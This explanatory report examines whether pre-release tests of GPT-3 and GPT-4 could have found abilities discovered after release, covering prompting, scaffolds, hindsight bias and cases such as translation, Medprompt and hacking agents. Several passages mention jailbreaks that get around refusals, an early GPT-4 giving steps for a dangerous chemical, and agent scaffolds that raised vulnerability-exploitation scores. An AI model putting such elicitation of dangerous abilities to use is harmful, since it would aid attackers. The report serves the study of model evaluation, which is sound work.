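# Whether pre-release testing could have found capabilities that were discovered after release

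## Language models, their release, and the tests run before it

A large language model is a program that continues a given text with words that could plausibly come next. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet. By continuing text, the trained model can answer questions, translate, write code or hold a conversation. These abilities come from the training and are not programmed individually, so the developer has to test a new model after training to find out which of them it has.

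Between 2020 and 2024, users and outside researchers repeatedly found abilities in publicly available models that pre-release testing had missed and developers had not reported. These ranged from working through a problem in steps to acting as agents, which means carrying out a task through a series of actions with software tools. Whether developers could have found these abilities before release matters for decisions about training and releasing models. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, argued that developers should base those decisions partly on tests for dangerous abilities, such as attacking computer systems or helping someone to acquire weapons. Decisions made this way are less reliable if the tests miss abilities that a model has.

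### Prompts, training and scaffolds

The prompt is the text a user gives a model. Software splits it into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. For GPT-3, the model OpenAI described in May 2020, a token averaged about 0.7 words. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A one-paragraph answer takes about a hundred rounds. Because of the randomness, the same prompt can produce a good answer on one try and a poor one on the next.

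Training uses the same operation. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) explains that the correct answer for each training example is the token that came next in the original document, so the model learns to continue text the way people write it. A model with only this training is called a base model, and GPT-3 was one. A base model is not trained to treat its prompt as a request. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that when the model was given a proposed first sentence for a news article, it often continued as if the sentence were a tweet and produced invented replies. When the researchers put three earlier news articles before a new headline, the model reliably produced short articles.

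Those three articles served as examples. A few-shot prompt contains several solved examples of the task, a one-shot prompt contains one, and a zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction. None of these prompts changes the model's parameters, which are the numbers set during training (175 billion of them in GPT-3). Fine-tuning does change them, because the developer continues training a finished model on a smaller set of examples or rewards. Before GPT-3, fine-tuning was the usual way to get a language model to do a particular task, and it typically took thousands of examples or more.

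A test in the GPT-3 paper shows how much the prompt matters. Brown and colleagues put a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word, so that "succession" became "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and asked GPT-3 to recover the original. Over 10,000 words, it succeeded 8% of the time when given only an instruction, and a tester who stopped there would have concluded that GPT-3 lacked the ability. It succeeded 45% of the time with one example and about 67% with a hundred.

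Developers have since added a stage of training so that models can follow a plain request without examples. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the version used for GPT-4. Contractors write good answers to sample prompts, and OpenAI fine-tunes the base model to imitate them. The contractors then rank several of the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and its predictions are used as the reward in another round of training. OpenAI calls this reinforcement learning from human feedback, and this report calls it "instruction training" for short. It also teaches models to refuse certain requests.

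A language model alone produces only text. To take actions, it needs a scaffold (also called a harness), a program that lets it use tools, read the results and act repeatedly. One of the outside testers of GPT-4 built a scaffold for chemistry. The prompt contained a list of tools that could search the literature, look up a molecule, propose a modified compound or check a supplier's catalogue, along with instructions to write the name of a tool and an input. The scaffold ran that tool, added the result to the text and let the model continue, for as many rounds as the task needed. Starting from a leukaemia drug, GPT-4 with the scaffold found alternative compounds that were for sale, which it could not have looked up in a catalogue on its own.

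### Capabilities, default behaviour and claims of inability

In this report, a capability is something a model can do under at least one feasible way of using it. Default behaviour is what the model does when someone makes an ordinary request with no special preparation. For example, GPT-3 could remove inserted symbols, but it mostly failed to do so zero-shot, with no examples in the prompt. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, repeated sampling or further training, and an elicitation strategy is one particular way of doing this.

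Developers can use instruction training to change a model's default behaviour without removing the underlying capability. When a tester asked how to make a dangerous chemical at home, an early version of GPT-4 gave steps and a reaction scheme, while the March 2023 version answered with an apology. That change does not show that the capability was gone, and OpenAI acknowledged that "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's refusals, still existed. OpenAI's exam results suggest that instruction training leaves most abilities unchanged, because the base model and the instruction-trained model did equally well on average on multiple-choice questions, though scores on a test of common misconceptions rose considerably after the extra training.

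An inability claim is a statement, based on tests, that a model lacks a given capability. The GPT-3 paper contains an unusually plain one: "None of the models can reverse the letters in a word." The evidence looks strong, since the largest model recovered less than half a percent of 10,000 words spelled backwards, with or without examples. The model probably failed because it receives tokens, not letters, and has to work out the spelling inside each token before it can rearrange the letters.

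But "can" covers every feasible way of using the models, and Brown and colleagues had tried only prompts with zero, one and a hundred examples, without fine-tuning. A single prompt, tool or fine-tuning recipe that got one of their models to reverse words would refute the claim, while failed attempts only make it more probable, by an amount that depends on how varied and competent the attempts were.

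A later discovery therefore also weakens other claims based on the same testing procedure. Suppose testers use one procedure to conclude that a model lacks ten abilities, and a user then demonstrates one of them. The procedure missed something it was meant to find, so the other nine conclusions deserve less confidence. OpenAI's claims about GPT-4 were more carefully worded than the sentence about reversed words. For example, after a preliminary test by an outside group, OpenAI wrote that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own. A later discovery would do less damage to a hedged claim like this, but the hedge doesn't tell readers how thoroughly the testers had searched.

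### The tests of GPT-3

OpenAI released GPT-3 in stages. On June 11, 2020, after the May paper, OpenAI (2020) announced an interface through which other people's software could send prompts to its new models. Users had to request access, and one reason OpenAI gave for applying was to "help us explore the strengths and limits of this technology". Reddit, Quizlet and researchers at the Middlebury Institute were among those who had piloted the interface before its launch, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*. By September 22, OpenAI (2020) had received tens of thousands of applications.

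For the published tests, the paper's 31 authors, nearly all at OpenAI, ran GPT-3 on more than two dozen existing datasets and several tasks they devised. The datasets covered factual questions, translation, reading comprehension, common sense and logical inference between sentences. Each task came in zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot form. The few-shot form usually had between 10 and 100 examples, as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens the model could take in at once. Where a dataset had a separate practice portion, they tried a few different numbers of examples there and used the best one for the final score.

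"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tested GPT-3 on ten kinds of arithmetic problem, with 2,000 instances of each. It posed each problem as a question, with the answer to follow immediately, and counted only exact answers as correct. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and about a quarter of the four-digit ones. The paper also tested whether people could tell the model's news articles from real ones. Around 80 people in the United States were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

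"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tested whether a much larger model would be better at picking up a task from its prompt. It did not search for the most GPT-3 could do. It left fine-tuning to future work and varied the number of examples far more than the wording of the prompt or the form of the answer. The scores are therefore best read as GPT-3's performance under one family of prompts. Reynolds and McDonell soon argued that the zero-shot scores in particular were well below what the model could reach.

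### The tests of GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, on March 14, 2023. The GPT-4 technical report describes six months of safety research, risk assessment and revision before the launch, and OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* gives the period as "more than 6 months". Some safety testing began before training finished, on saved versions of the model.

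From August 2022, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to probe the model. Their fields included cybersecurity, chemistry, biological and nuclear risk, disinformation, law, education, healthcare and economics. They looked for harmful advice, help with weapons, invasions of privacy, usefulness for propaganda and hacking, and what OpenAI called "risky emergent behaviors", such as seeking power. OpenAI conceded that its choice of experts introduced biases, since most had ties to English-speaking Western countries and they tended to have advanced degrees or industry experience. OpenAI also ran automated tests that measured how often a version of the model produced hate speech, advice on self-harm or advice on illegal acts.

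OpenAI also ran GPT-4 on benchmarks and exams, separately from the risk testing. On a simulated bar exam, it scored around the top 10% of test takers. For the standard academic benchmarks, OpenAI mostly used few-shot prompts, much as it had for GPT-3 in 2020. On grade-school mathematics it also used chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write intermediate reasoning steps before its answer. Researchers had published that method in 2022, between the two releases, and GPT-3's published tests had not included it. The retrospective *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) credits the GPT-4 report with setting a precedent for later releases by presenting benchmark comparisons, safety findings and limitations together.

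The seven months and 50 experts that went into testing GPT-4 were a far larger effort than anything in the GPT-3 paper, but these figures somewhat overstate it. The experts worked with early versions of GPT-4 and forerunners of the released version. OpenAI dates its own adversarial testing of the launch version to March 10, four days before release, although it had already tested several similar versions. It concentrated on instruction-trained versions because the experts had found the base model hard to use. The risk analysis did not cover custom fine-tuning or image input. The Alignment Research Center, the outside group that tested GPT-4 as an agent, could neither fine-tune the model nor use the final version. OpenAI was open about most of this. It called the risk analysis "not comprehensive" and expected to learn more after launch.

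Two months later, Shevlane and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, gave reasons to expect the same of any model. Users may find applications or ways of prompting that no tester thought of, and the developer may change the model after release by training it further or connecting it to new tools. Both happened to the models in the table.

| Date | Release or later discovery |
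|---|---|
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes the paper on GPT-3 |
| June 2020 | OpenAI opens GPT-3 to approved applicants |
| 2020 | Users lead GPT-3 through mathematical problems in steps |
| February 2021 | Reynolds and McDonell report better zero-shot translation from GPT-3 models with a simpler prompt |
| January 2022 | Researchers publish chain-of-thought prompting with worked examples |
| May 2022 | Researchers report that "Let's think step by step" works without examples |
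| August 2022 | OpenAI finishes training GPT-4 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| Spring 2023 | Independent developers publish general-purpose agent programs that run on GPT-4 |
| April 2024 | Researchers report that a GPT-4 agent can exploit known software vulnerabilities |

One view is that methods available at release would have revealed most of the abilities discovered later, and that developers missed them because they did not try hard enough. The opposing view is that nobody can try every way of drawing out a model's abilities before release, because there are too many ways and they depend too much on later inventions.

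## What it means to say that testing could have found a capability

Both views depend on the claim that testers could have found a capability they missed before release. Whether that is true depends on which facts one holds fixed. *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (Lewis, 1976) argues that something can happen if it is compatible with certain facts, and that the context determines which facts those are. For example, a person who has never studied Finnish can speak it if we consider only facts about human throats, but not if we also consider their education. Similarly, a tester in 2020 could have typed a prompt that nobody thought of until 2022 if we consider only the model and the keyboard. It is much less clear whether they could have done so given what they knew at the time.

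Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on “The Paradoxes of Time Travel”*, objects that logical compatibility is too weak a condition, because speaking Finnish is logically compatible with never having learned it. Similarly, a tester who has never heard of a trick might type it by accident, but that doesn't mean testing could have found it. The claim that testing could have found a capability has to be about what a realistic search would probably have turned up.

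### Three readings of "could have found"

In the weakest sense, saying that testing could have found a capability means that some possible test would have shown it. Such a capability is *detectable*. If the model has not changed since release, almost every capability discovered later is detectable, because the user's demonstration is a test that would have worked on the first day. We can therefore infer almost nothing about the testers from the fact that a capability was detectable.

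A capability is *findable* if testers could have discovered it with the methods, knowledge, access and resources they had or could have obtained. For example, the Alignment Research Center could not fine-tune GPT-4 when it tested the model, but OpenAI could have given it that access, so a capability that only fine-tuning would reveal might still have been findable.

A capability is *foreseeable* if a competent tester, knowing what the field knew at the time, had reason to run the test that would have revealed it instead of the many others available. People who accuse a developer of carelessness for missing a capability need to show that it was foreseeable in this sense.

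Patent law has a similar standard. Mandel's *A Nonobvious Comparison* explains that an inventor in the United States can get a patent only if the invention would not have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field before the application date. A fixed date and level of skill are also useful for judging testers. But neither Congress nor the courts have defined "obvious", and Mandel found that decision-makers in similar positions often disagreed about it. People may disagree in the same way about whether testers could have foreseen a capability.

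Unlike inventors, testers often have reason to run a test that will probably find nothing, because missing a dangerous ability could do so much harm. The law of negligence accounts for this better. Mandel cites Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which people should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the cost of the injury.

The readings give different answers in the following invented example. A developer tests a new model on scheduling puzzles, such as fitting twelve meetings into three rooms, and it solves 5% of them. The testers try plain instructions, solved examples and a few rewordings, and conclude that the model is poor at scheduling. A year later, a user who knits finds that the same model solves 80% of the puzzles when they are laid out as knitting patterns.

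This capability was detectable, because the user's prompt would have worked on release day. It was arguably also findable, because a program could have rewritten 20 puzzles in each of 10,000 document formats, including knitting patterns. At a tenth of a cent per prompt, the run would have cost $200.

But the ability was not foreseeable. Nobody had reported that layout mattered so much for these puzzles, and knitting patterns looked no more promising than recipes or train timetables. Suppose the run would have cost $5,000, including staff time, and had one chance in a thousand of revealing anything. By Hand's formula, it was worth doing only if missing the ability would cost more than $5 million, which seems implausible for a meeting planner.

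The conclusion would change if the capability were the ability to attack a power grid, since the possible damage would far exceed $5 million. It would also change if, a month before release, someone had posted that an earlier model could solve seating plans written as knitting patterns, because a competent tester would then have had a specific reason to test for this.

### What counts as a capability in the first place

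These readings apply only if the later demonstration shows a real capability, and one impressive output is not enough to show that. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a program that chooses every token at random. It could produce any correct answer by chance, but nobody would say that it can do arithmetic. They suggest that practitioners usually use a stricter standard, by which a model has an ability if it succeeds reliably across many instances of the task under some set of conditions, including the prompt.

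Harding and Sharadin add that the success must not be a coincidence. A model instructed to answer "57" to everything will get 23 + 34 right without doing any addition. Memorisation can have the same effect on a larger scale. They cite researchers who tested GPT-4's causal reasoning and found that it had largely memorised one of the standard datasets.

How reliably a model must succeed at a task to count as capable of it is partly a matter of choice. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds for the probability of success. Below the lower one, which is close to zero, success is practically impossible, and above the higher one the model is reliable. Tasks between the two belong to neither group. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) averages performance over a range of prompts and requires the result to hold when the wording changes slightly. It also recognises "latent" capabilities,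 which prompting or other steering can bring out without further training.

The average over prompts is the wrong measure for post-release discoveries, because a user needs only one prompt that works reliably. The knitting example would count as a capability if the successful layout worked on new puzzles, even if every other layout failed.

### The questions put to each case

Four questions help to explain why testers missed a capability. Each needs its own kind of evidence.

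| Question | Evidence for "yes" | Evidence for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Did the method exist at release? | A paper, program or public post from before release describes it | A thorough search finds no earlier description, even for other models |
| Did it need an insight nobody had? | People worked on the same problem before release and tried only other approaches | An earlier description exists, or several people found the method independently soon after release |
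| Did it need an enabling condition that came later? | The demonstration fails with the model and interface as they were at release | It works without the later tool or update, or testers could have built the tool themselves |
| Did it depend on the scale of use? | Success is rare, or finding it took knowledge that few testers had | A small team can repeat the discovery with a modest number of attempts |

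A method may exist for one kind of task before anyone thinks of using it for another, so applying an existing method may still have taken an insight. A single earlier document is enough to refute a claim that nobody had the insight, which makes it as easy to refute as a claim of inability.

An enabling condition is something outside the model without which the capability could not be shown, such as a tool, an interface or a model update. Whether a missing tool prevented testers from finding a capability depends on how much work the tool would have taken to build and whether it required other things that did not exist yet. The lack of a published tool at release does not by itself show that testers lacked the means. One of GPT-4's outside testers, for example, built a chemistry scaffold before the launch.

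Scale of use covers both the number of attempts and the variety of people making them. If a model shows a behaviour in one answer out of a thousand, a team that samples ten answers has about a 1% chance of seeing it, and with 3,000 answers the chance rises to about 95%. A developer can easily generate 3,000 answers if it already knows what to ask and can recognise a success. It is much harder to imitate the range of things that a large public knows and wants. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that some abilities come to light only after a developer deploys a model to a million people. His remark could refer to the number of attempts or the variety of users, which call for different remedies.

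A single case can get several "yes" answers, because the questions concern different parts of the same history. In the knitting example, the discovery needed an insight, which came from someone with an unusual background. A large public was more likely to include such a person than a small test team was. Recording such a case means keeping every answer and then asking, for each obstacle, whether removing it alone would have let testers find the capability.

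If testers needed both a tool and the idea for a prompt, and had neither, the case counts under both headings. The knitting example also counts under two headings, with a note that either the right idea or a much more varied group of testers might have been enough. Where the evidence does not settle a question, the answer is "unclear".

### Dates, versions and tools

A model's release date is the first day that people outside the developer's chosen testers could get access to it. For GPT-3 this is June 11, 2020, not the date of its paper in May, although OpenAI still decided which applicants to admit.

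A discovery dates from its first public demonstration, even if that was an informal post and a paper followed much later. For example, users demonstrated step-by-step reasoning in 2020, and the paper on chain-of-thought prompting came out in 2022. Dating the discovery from the paper would overstate by more than a year how long the ability went unnoticed. If there is no record of an earlier demonstration, the paper's date is only the latest possible date of discovery.

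Developers often change a model and keep its name. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model by its architecture and parameters, and by that definition further training produces a different model. A demonstration on an updated version therefore does not show that the original had the ability. The best evidence would come from repeating the demonstration on the original. If the developer has withdrawn the original, it remains possible that the update enabled the ability.

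Published studies often leave out details needed to check whether testing could have found a capability. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 records of academic papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluated language models. Among the papers they could examine in full, only 18.4% gave the date of the evaluation. Some recent models have a setting that makes them reason at length before answering, and only 21.2% of the papers examined in full on such models reported whether it was on. Readers of the rest cannot tell whether a reported failure was due to the model or the setting.

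Whether a model has a capability also depends on where the model ends and its tools begin. Harding and Sharadin treat the model as the core function that turns tokens into scores for the next token, and everything around it, including the scaffold, as test conditions. They allow that a sufficiently complex scaffold may amount to a new model. On this approach, the leukaemia-drug result belongs to GPT-4 with its chemistry scaffold, not to GPT-4 alone. By the same rule, if a perfect filter blocked every harmful answer, the public product would lack the harmful ability, but the model inside it would still have it.

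What a person can do with a model's help also differs from what the model can do alone. Harding and Sharadin point out that a model might help inexperienced programmers create malicious software even if it could not create that software by itself.

### Capabilities that never become famous

The well-known cases of capabilities discovered after release are all failures of testing, because a capability that testers report before release cannot be discovered later. For example, testers learned before GPT-4's launch that it could explain how to make a dangerous chemical, so that testing success is not among the well-known cases.

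A list of famous misses cannot show how often testing fails, because it leaves out the capabilities that testers caught. If testers missed ten capabilities and caught ten others, they missed half. If they missed ten and caught ten thousand, they missed about 0.1%. The list would be the same in both cases. Mandel describes a similar filter in the patent system, where applicants appeal only when an examiner has refused them. He expects the share of applications that deserve refusal to grow at each stage of appeal, so the refusal rate among appeals is a poor guide to the rate among all applications.

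The list also leaves out capabilities that nobody has found yet. CFG compares evaluators to people on an Easter egg hunt who do not know how many eggs there are. Leaving out undiscovered capabilities makes testing look better than it is, and nobody knows whether this outweighs the opposite effect of leaving out testing's successes.

The list probably also over-represents simple tricks, because a one-line prompt that turns failure into success is easier to retell, and so more likely to become famous, than a fine-tuning recipe that took months. One well-documented case is still enough to show that a certain kind of miss happens, but estimating how often it happens would require a list of capabilities compiled without knowing which ones the tests had caught.

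### Why simple tricks look obvious afterwards

Telling a model to reason step by step looks obvious to anyone who has seen it work. Once people know how something turned out, they overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, first published in 1975) reports the classic experiments. Fischhoff gave students a description of about 150 words of an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and a list of four possible outcomes. He randomly divided the students into five groups. One group received nothing else. Each of the other four also read a sentence that gave a different outcome as the true one, so three of them received false information. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the description.

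Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. False reports had the same effect. Students who believed the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome an average of 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among students who were not told the outcome. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, which covered four events, the reported outcome seemed more likely to students who had read the report, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The reports multiplied the odds most when the outcome had seemed unlikely beforehand.

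Asking people to ignore what they knew hardly helped. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students the outcome and asked them to answer as if they had not known it, and their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. He then asked 94 students to guess the answers of other students who had not known the outcome. Those who knew the outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not. Anyone who asks what OpenAI's testers should have tried in 2020 already knows what worked, and so faces much the same task as these students.

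*Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat these experiments and two failures. The successful one, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), had 890 participants. It repeated the experiment in which students had to ignore the outcome, and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The two failures, from 2024 and 2025, were in studies that also covered depressive symptoms. But evidence for the bias doesn't depend on this design alone. Mandel cites a meta-analysis of more than 120 studies of hindsight.

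Mandel's own experiments come closest to the question about testers, because they concern whether an invention was obvious. He gave mock jurors the background to an invention and the problem the inventor faced, but told only some of them the solution. For a baseball training product, 34% of those who had not seen the solution thought it would have been obvious, compared with 71% of those who had. For a fishing lure, the figures were 23% and 54%. In *Patently Non-Obvious* (2006), Mandel found that jury instructions explicitly warning against hindsight did not reduce the bias.

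Since warning people about hindsight bias does not work, judgments about testers should start from documents written before the discovery. Even these can mislead, because knowing the outcome also changes which details seem relevant. In Fischhoff's experiments, students who read of a British victory gave more weight to a sentence about British officers learning caution from their defeats, and those who read of a Gurkha victory gave it slightly less. Someone who already knows the successful prompt will likewise find old posts that seem to point towards it. A fair check has to include the other suggestions that looked equally promising at the time, and count how many tests the developer would have needed to cover them all.

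Hindsight can also make developers too confident in their current tests. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns that people who see no surprises in the past underestimate how much they have to learn. A developer that regards an earlier miss as a silly oversight may add the missing prompt to its tests and assume the problem is solved.

Excusing every miss as hindsight would be just as wrong. About a third of Mandel's jurors called the baseball product obvious without having seen it, so some of the people who say testers should have thought of something would also have called it obvious beforehand.

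## Methods that existed at release and were not applied

People made some later discoveries by applying methods that were already public when the developer tested the model, but that the testers had not used on the same tasks. The extra work ranged from rewriting one line of a prompt to several weeks of programming.

### French translation and the wording of the prompt

The GPT-3 paper measured translation in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that compares a machine's translation with a human translator's. BLEU counts how many of the machine's words and runs of two, three and four words also appear in the human version. Suppose the human wrote "The meeting starts at noon" and the machine wrote "The meeting begins at noon". Four of the five words match, and so do two of the four word pairs, but none of the longer runs do. A good translation can therefore lose many points, and so can a model that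 translates correctly and then keeps writing, because the extra words don't match anything in the human version.

Brown and colleagues used different formats for prompts with and without examples. The zero-shot prompt asked "What is the English translation of" the French sentence, between "Q:" and "A:". The prompts with examples used an equals sign between each French sentence and its translation. From French to English, the full model scored 21.2 with the zero-shot prompt, 33.7 with one example and 39.2 with 64. The paper attributed the rise to the examples, but the format had also changed.

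In February 2021, Reynolds and McDonell tested the format separately. They reran OpenAI's prompts on Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered through its interface, and compared them with prompts of their own. Their simplest prompt was "French:" and the sentence to translate, followed by "English:" on a new line. In another, they wrote that a "masterful French translator" was about to translate the phrase flawlessly. Curie's BLEU scores were as follows.

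| Prompt | No examples | One example | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's formats, rerun | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| "French:" / "English:" | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |
| "Masterful French translator" | 32.9 | – | – |

With no examples, the plain prompt scored more than five points higher than OpenAI's format with ten examples. On Babbage, a still smaller model, the plain prompt scored 23.5, slightly below the ten-example score of 25.1, but the translator prompt scored 26.5.

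The size of the effect is uncertain. Reynolds and McDonell assumed that Curie was the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, for which OpenAI had published scores of 22.4 zero-shot and 38.3 with 64 examples. When they reran the zero-shot test, they got a lower score than the published one, perhaps because OpenAI had changed the interface or used settings they did not know about. Limits on the interface also prevented them from repeating the 64-example test, and the plain prompt never beat OpenAI's best published result.

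Curie may also have been smaller than they assumed. EleutherAI's *gpt3 model sizes* compares benchmark scores and finds that Curie matches the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. OpenAI had published scores for that version of 15.5 zero-shot and 36.4 with 64 examples. If Curie is that version, the plain prompt more than doubled the zero-shot score and came within about three points of the 64-example score.

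An independent test found a smaller gain, and only in one direction. *Cedille* (2022) used a similar prompt with colons and, from French to English, measured 27.2 for Curie and 27.7 for the full GPT-3, which had scored 21.2 in OpenAI's paper. From English to French, the full model scored 20.4, below the 25.2 in OpenAI's paper. The two tests used different scoring software, so small gaps mean little, but the colon format clearly did not improve every result.

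Reynolds and McDonell concluded that examples mainly help a model locate a task it has already learned. Ten pairs of sentences are too few to teach a model French, so the vocabulary and grammar must come from training. Adding a single example to the plain prompt even made the results worse, apparently because Curie treated the example and the new sentence as parts of one story.

Two later findings fit this explanation. *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation with Generative Language Models Only* (2021) reports that GPT-3's French-to-English score rose from 25.5 to 31.8 when the examples in the prompt were its own zero-shot translations, which added no outside knowledge of French. *BLOOM* (2022), which describes another large language model, reports that the two main problems in zero-shot translation were that the model kept writing after the translation or answered in the wrong language.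 Adding examples to the prompt greatly reduced both.

OpenAI's testers could have found the plain prompt in 2020. They had the knowledge it required, and two researchers with little time and money came up with it. Brown and colleagues could arguably have foreseen it too. They had written that GPT-3 "clearly" must have learned translation during training, so a low zero-shot score was a reason to suspect the prompt. They did not pursue this because their experiment compared model sizes and numbers of examples, and tuning the wording for each task would have made those comparisons harder.

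The GPT-3 paper's few-shot scores already showed that the model could translate French, so the paper underestimated only how well it could do so without examples.

### Web pages from a plain description

In July 2020, about a month after OpenAI opened the interface, the software developer Sharif Shameem showed GPT-3 writing the code for parts of web pages. The writer Gwern, who collected early experiments with the model, describes requests such as five buttons, each with a random colour and a number from 1 to 10. GPT-3 answered in JSX, a form of JavaScript for laying out pages, and the code often worked or needed only small repairs. Shameem also got it to produce a simple to-do list, and other users had it write database queries and create bar charts.

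OpenAI was reportedly surprised that GPT-3 could make websites in JavaScript. Matuschak's *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* quotes a news report of a talk by Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice president of research. According to Amodei, the company noticed while training GPT-3 that it could write Python, but learned from a user's tweet that it could make the JavaScript websites.

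OpenAI had good reason to look further into GPT-3's programming ability. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that OpenAI's researchers had found early on that GPT-3 could write simple programs from short English descriptions. In May 2020, the month of the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI collected code from 54 million public software projects and later used it to train a specialised programming model. The GPT-3 paper listed code auto-completion among the model's possible uses, and Gwern notes that the first homepage for the interface included an example of code completion.

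The paper's published tests covered language abilities, for which standard datasets existed, but included no programming task, even though the researchers' colleagues had already seen the model write Python. A tester could have found the model's ability to write web pages without any special method, by describing a page and reading the output. The ability was also foreseeable, because a competent tester who had seen the model write Python had an obvious reason to try JavaScript, the main programming language of the web.

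A formal test might still have missed GPT-3's ability to program. OpenAI later wrote a benchmark called HumanEval, which has 164 short Python problems with an average of nearly eight automatic checks each. An answer counts as correct only if it passes every check. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-3 solved none of the problems. This is compatible with Shameem's results, because a person who sees five buttons on a screen can judge the code useful even if it needs a small repair. But a tester in 2020 who relied on a benchmark like HumanEval would probably have reported that GPT-3 could not program.

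Amodei based his remark about deploying a model to a million people on this episode, but the episode is weak evidence that finding an ability takes that many people, because OpenAI was still admitting only approved applicants. A far smaller group than a million found the ability within weeks.

### GPT-4 on medical exams

GPT-4 did well on medical questions as soon as it came out. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) tested it in March 2023 on official practice material for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 scored more than 20 points above the pass mark of about 60%. On MedQA, a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the same style, it scored 81.4% with five examples in the prompt.

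The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, kept the prompts simple and had GPT-4 name the letter of its answer at once, without writing any reasoning. They noted in their paper that methods such as chain-of-thought prompting and "ensembling" (combining several answers to the same question) had considerably improved language models' scores on medical questions in earlier work. They left these methods out because they wanted a baseline that they could compare fairly with earlier models.

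Eight months later, an overlapping group added those methods. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, combined three techniques into a procedure they called Medprompt:

- **Choosing examples to suit the question.** A program searches a set of practice questions for the five that are most similar in meaning to the new one and puts them in the prompt. Reynolds and McDonell had already cited work that selected examples in this way, so the technique was public by February 2021.
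- **Adding reasoning to the examples.** GPT-4 itself writes the reasoning for each practice question, and the program discards any question on which it reaches the wrong answer. Chain-of-thought prompting with worked examples dates from January 2022.
- **Voting.** GPT-4 answers the new question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins. Researchers had published voting among several chains of thought in 2022. Shuffling the options counteracts a preference for certain positions in the list, which market researchers had studied in people by 1984.

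*From Medprompt to o1* (2024) describes these as run-time methods, because they steer a finished model while it answers.

With Medprompt, GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA, and its share of wrong answers fell from 18.6% to 9.8%. Chains of thought added 3.4 points, and few-shot examples and voting added about 2.2 points each, though the split depends on the order in which the researchers added them. GPT-4 also beat the 86.5% scored by Med-PaLM 2, a Google model with special medical training. Medprompt used five model calls per question, while some of Med-PaLM 2's answers took 44.

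Nori and colleagues set aside a fifth of the questions in each of their nine datasets until the end, to check that they had not fitted their prompts to the test. GPT-4 averaged 91.3% on those questions and 90.6% on the rest. The researchers could not rule out that some of the questions had been in GPT-4's training data. The 81.4% also came from the March study, so the gain would include any improvement OpenAI made to GPT-4 between the two studies.

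Testers who had applied only published methods in March 2023 might not have reached 90%. GPT-4 scored 83.8% with reasoning written by clinicians, five fixed examples and no voting, and 86.9% with reasoning it had written itself. That refinement took some experimenting to get right.

Even so, Medprompt is the clearest case here of a foreseeable gain. The March paper names most of the missing methods and gives evidence that they work on this kind of question. OpenAI had also already used chain-of-thought prompting in a mathematics test of GPT-4.

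GPT-4 could already pass the exam, so Medprompt did not reveal a new kind of ability. The gap in scores would still matter if a developer based a decision on the score. If a company had decided to restrict any model that scored above 85% on some test of dangerous knowledge, a gap of this size would have kept the model's score below the threshold and left it unrestricted.

### Negative findings about hacking

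A developer may decide to release a model partly because it scored low on tests of hacking ability. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 did not improve on existing tools for exploiting software vulnerabilities, although it could help with parts of an attack, such as drafting deceptive emails. In April 2024, Fang and colleagues reported that an agent built on GPT-4 could exploit known vulnerabilities when given public descriptions of them.

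Both findings can be true. OpenAI compared GPT-4 with other software and did not claim that the model was incapable of such attacks. OpenAI had also updated GPT-4 by the time of the later study, so the result does not show what the launch version could do. But a reader of the 2023 statement would not have expected the 2024 result. The main difference was that the later researchers put the model in a scaffold designed for the task.

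A similar reversal took only about two months in 2024. In April, Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests on which language models did poorly at exploiting vulnerabilities. In June, Google's security team Project Zero published Project Naptime, which ran models on Meta's tests inside a better agent and gave them several attempts. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov et al., 2024) reports that scores rose from 5% to 100% on one group of tests and from 24% to 76% on a harder group. Some of that rise comes from counting the best of several attempts. This is a reasonable measure of hacking ability when an attacker can try again after a failure, but less suitable when a failed attempt would raise an alarm.

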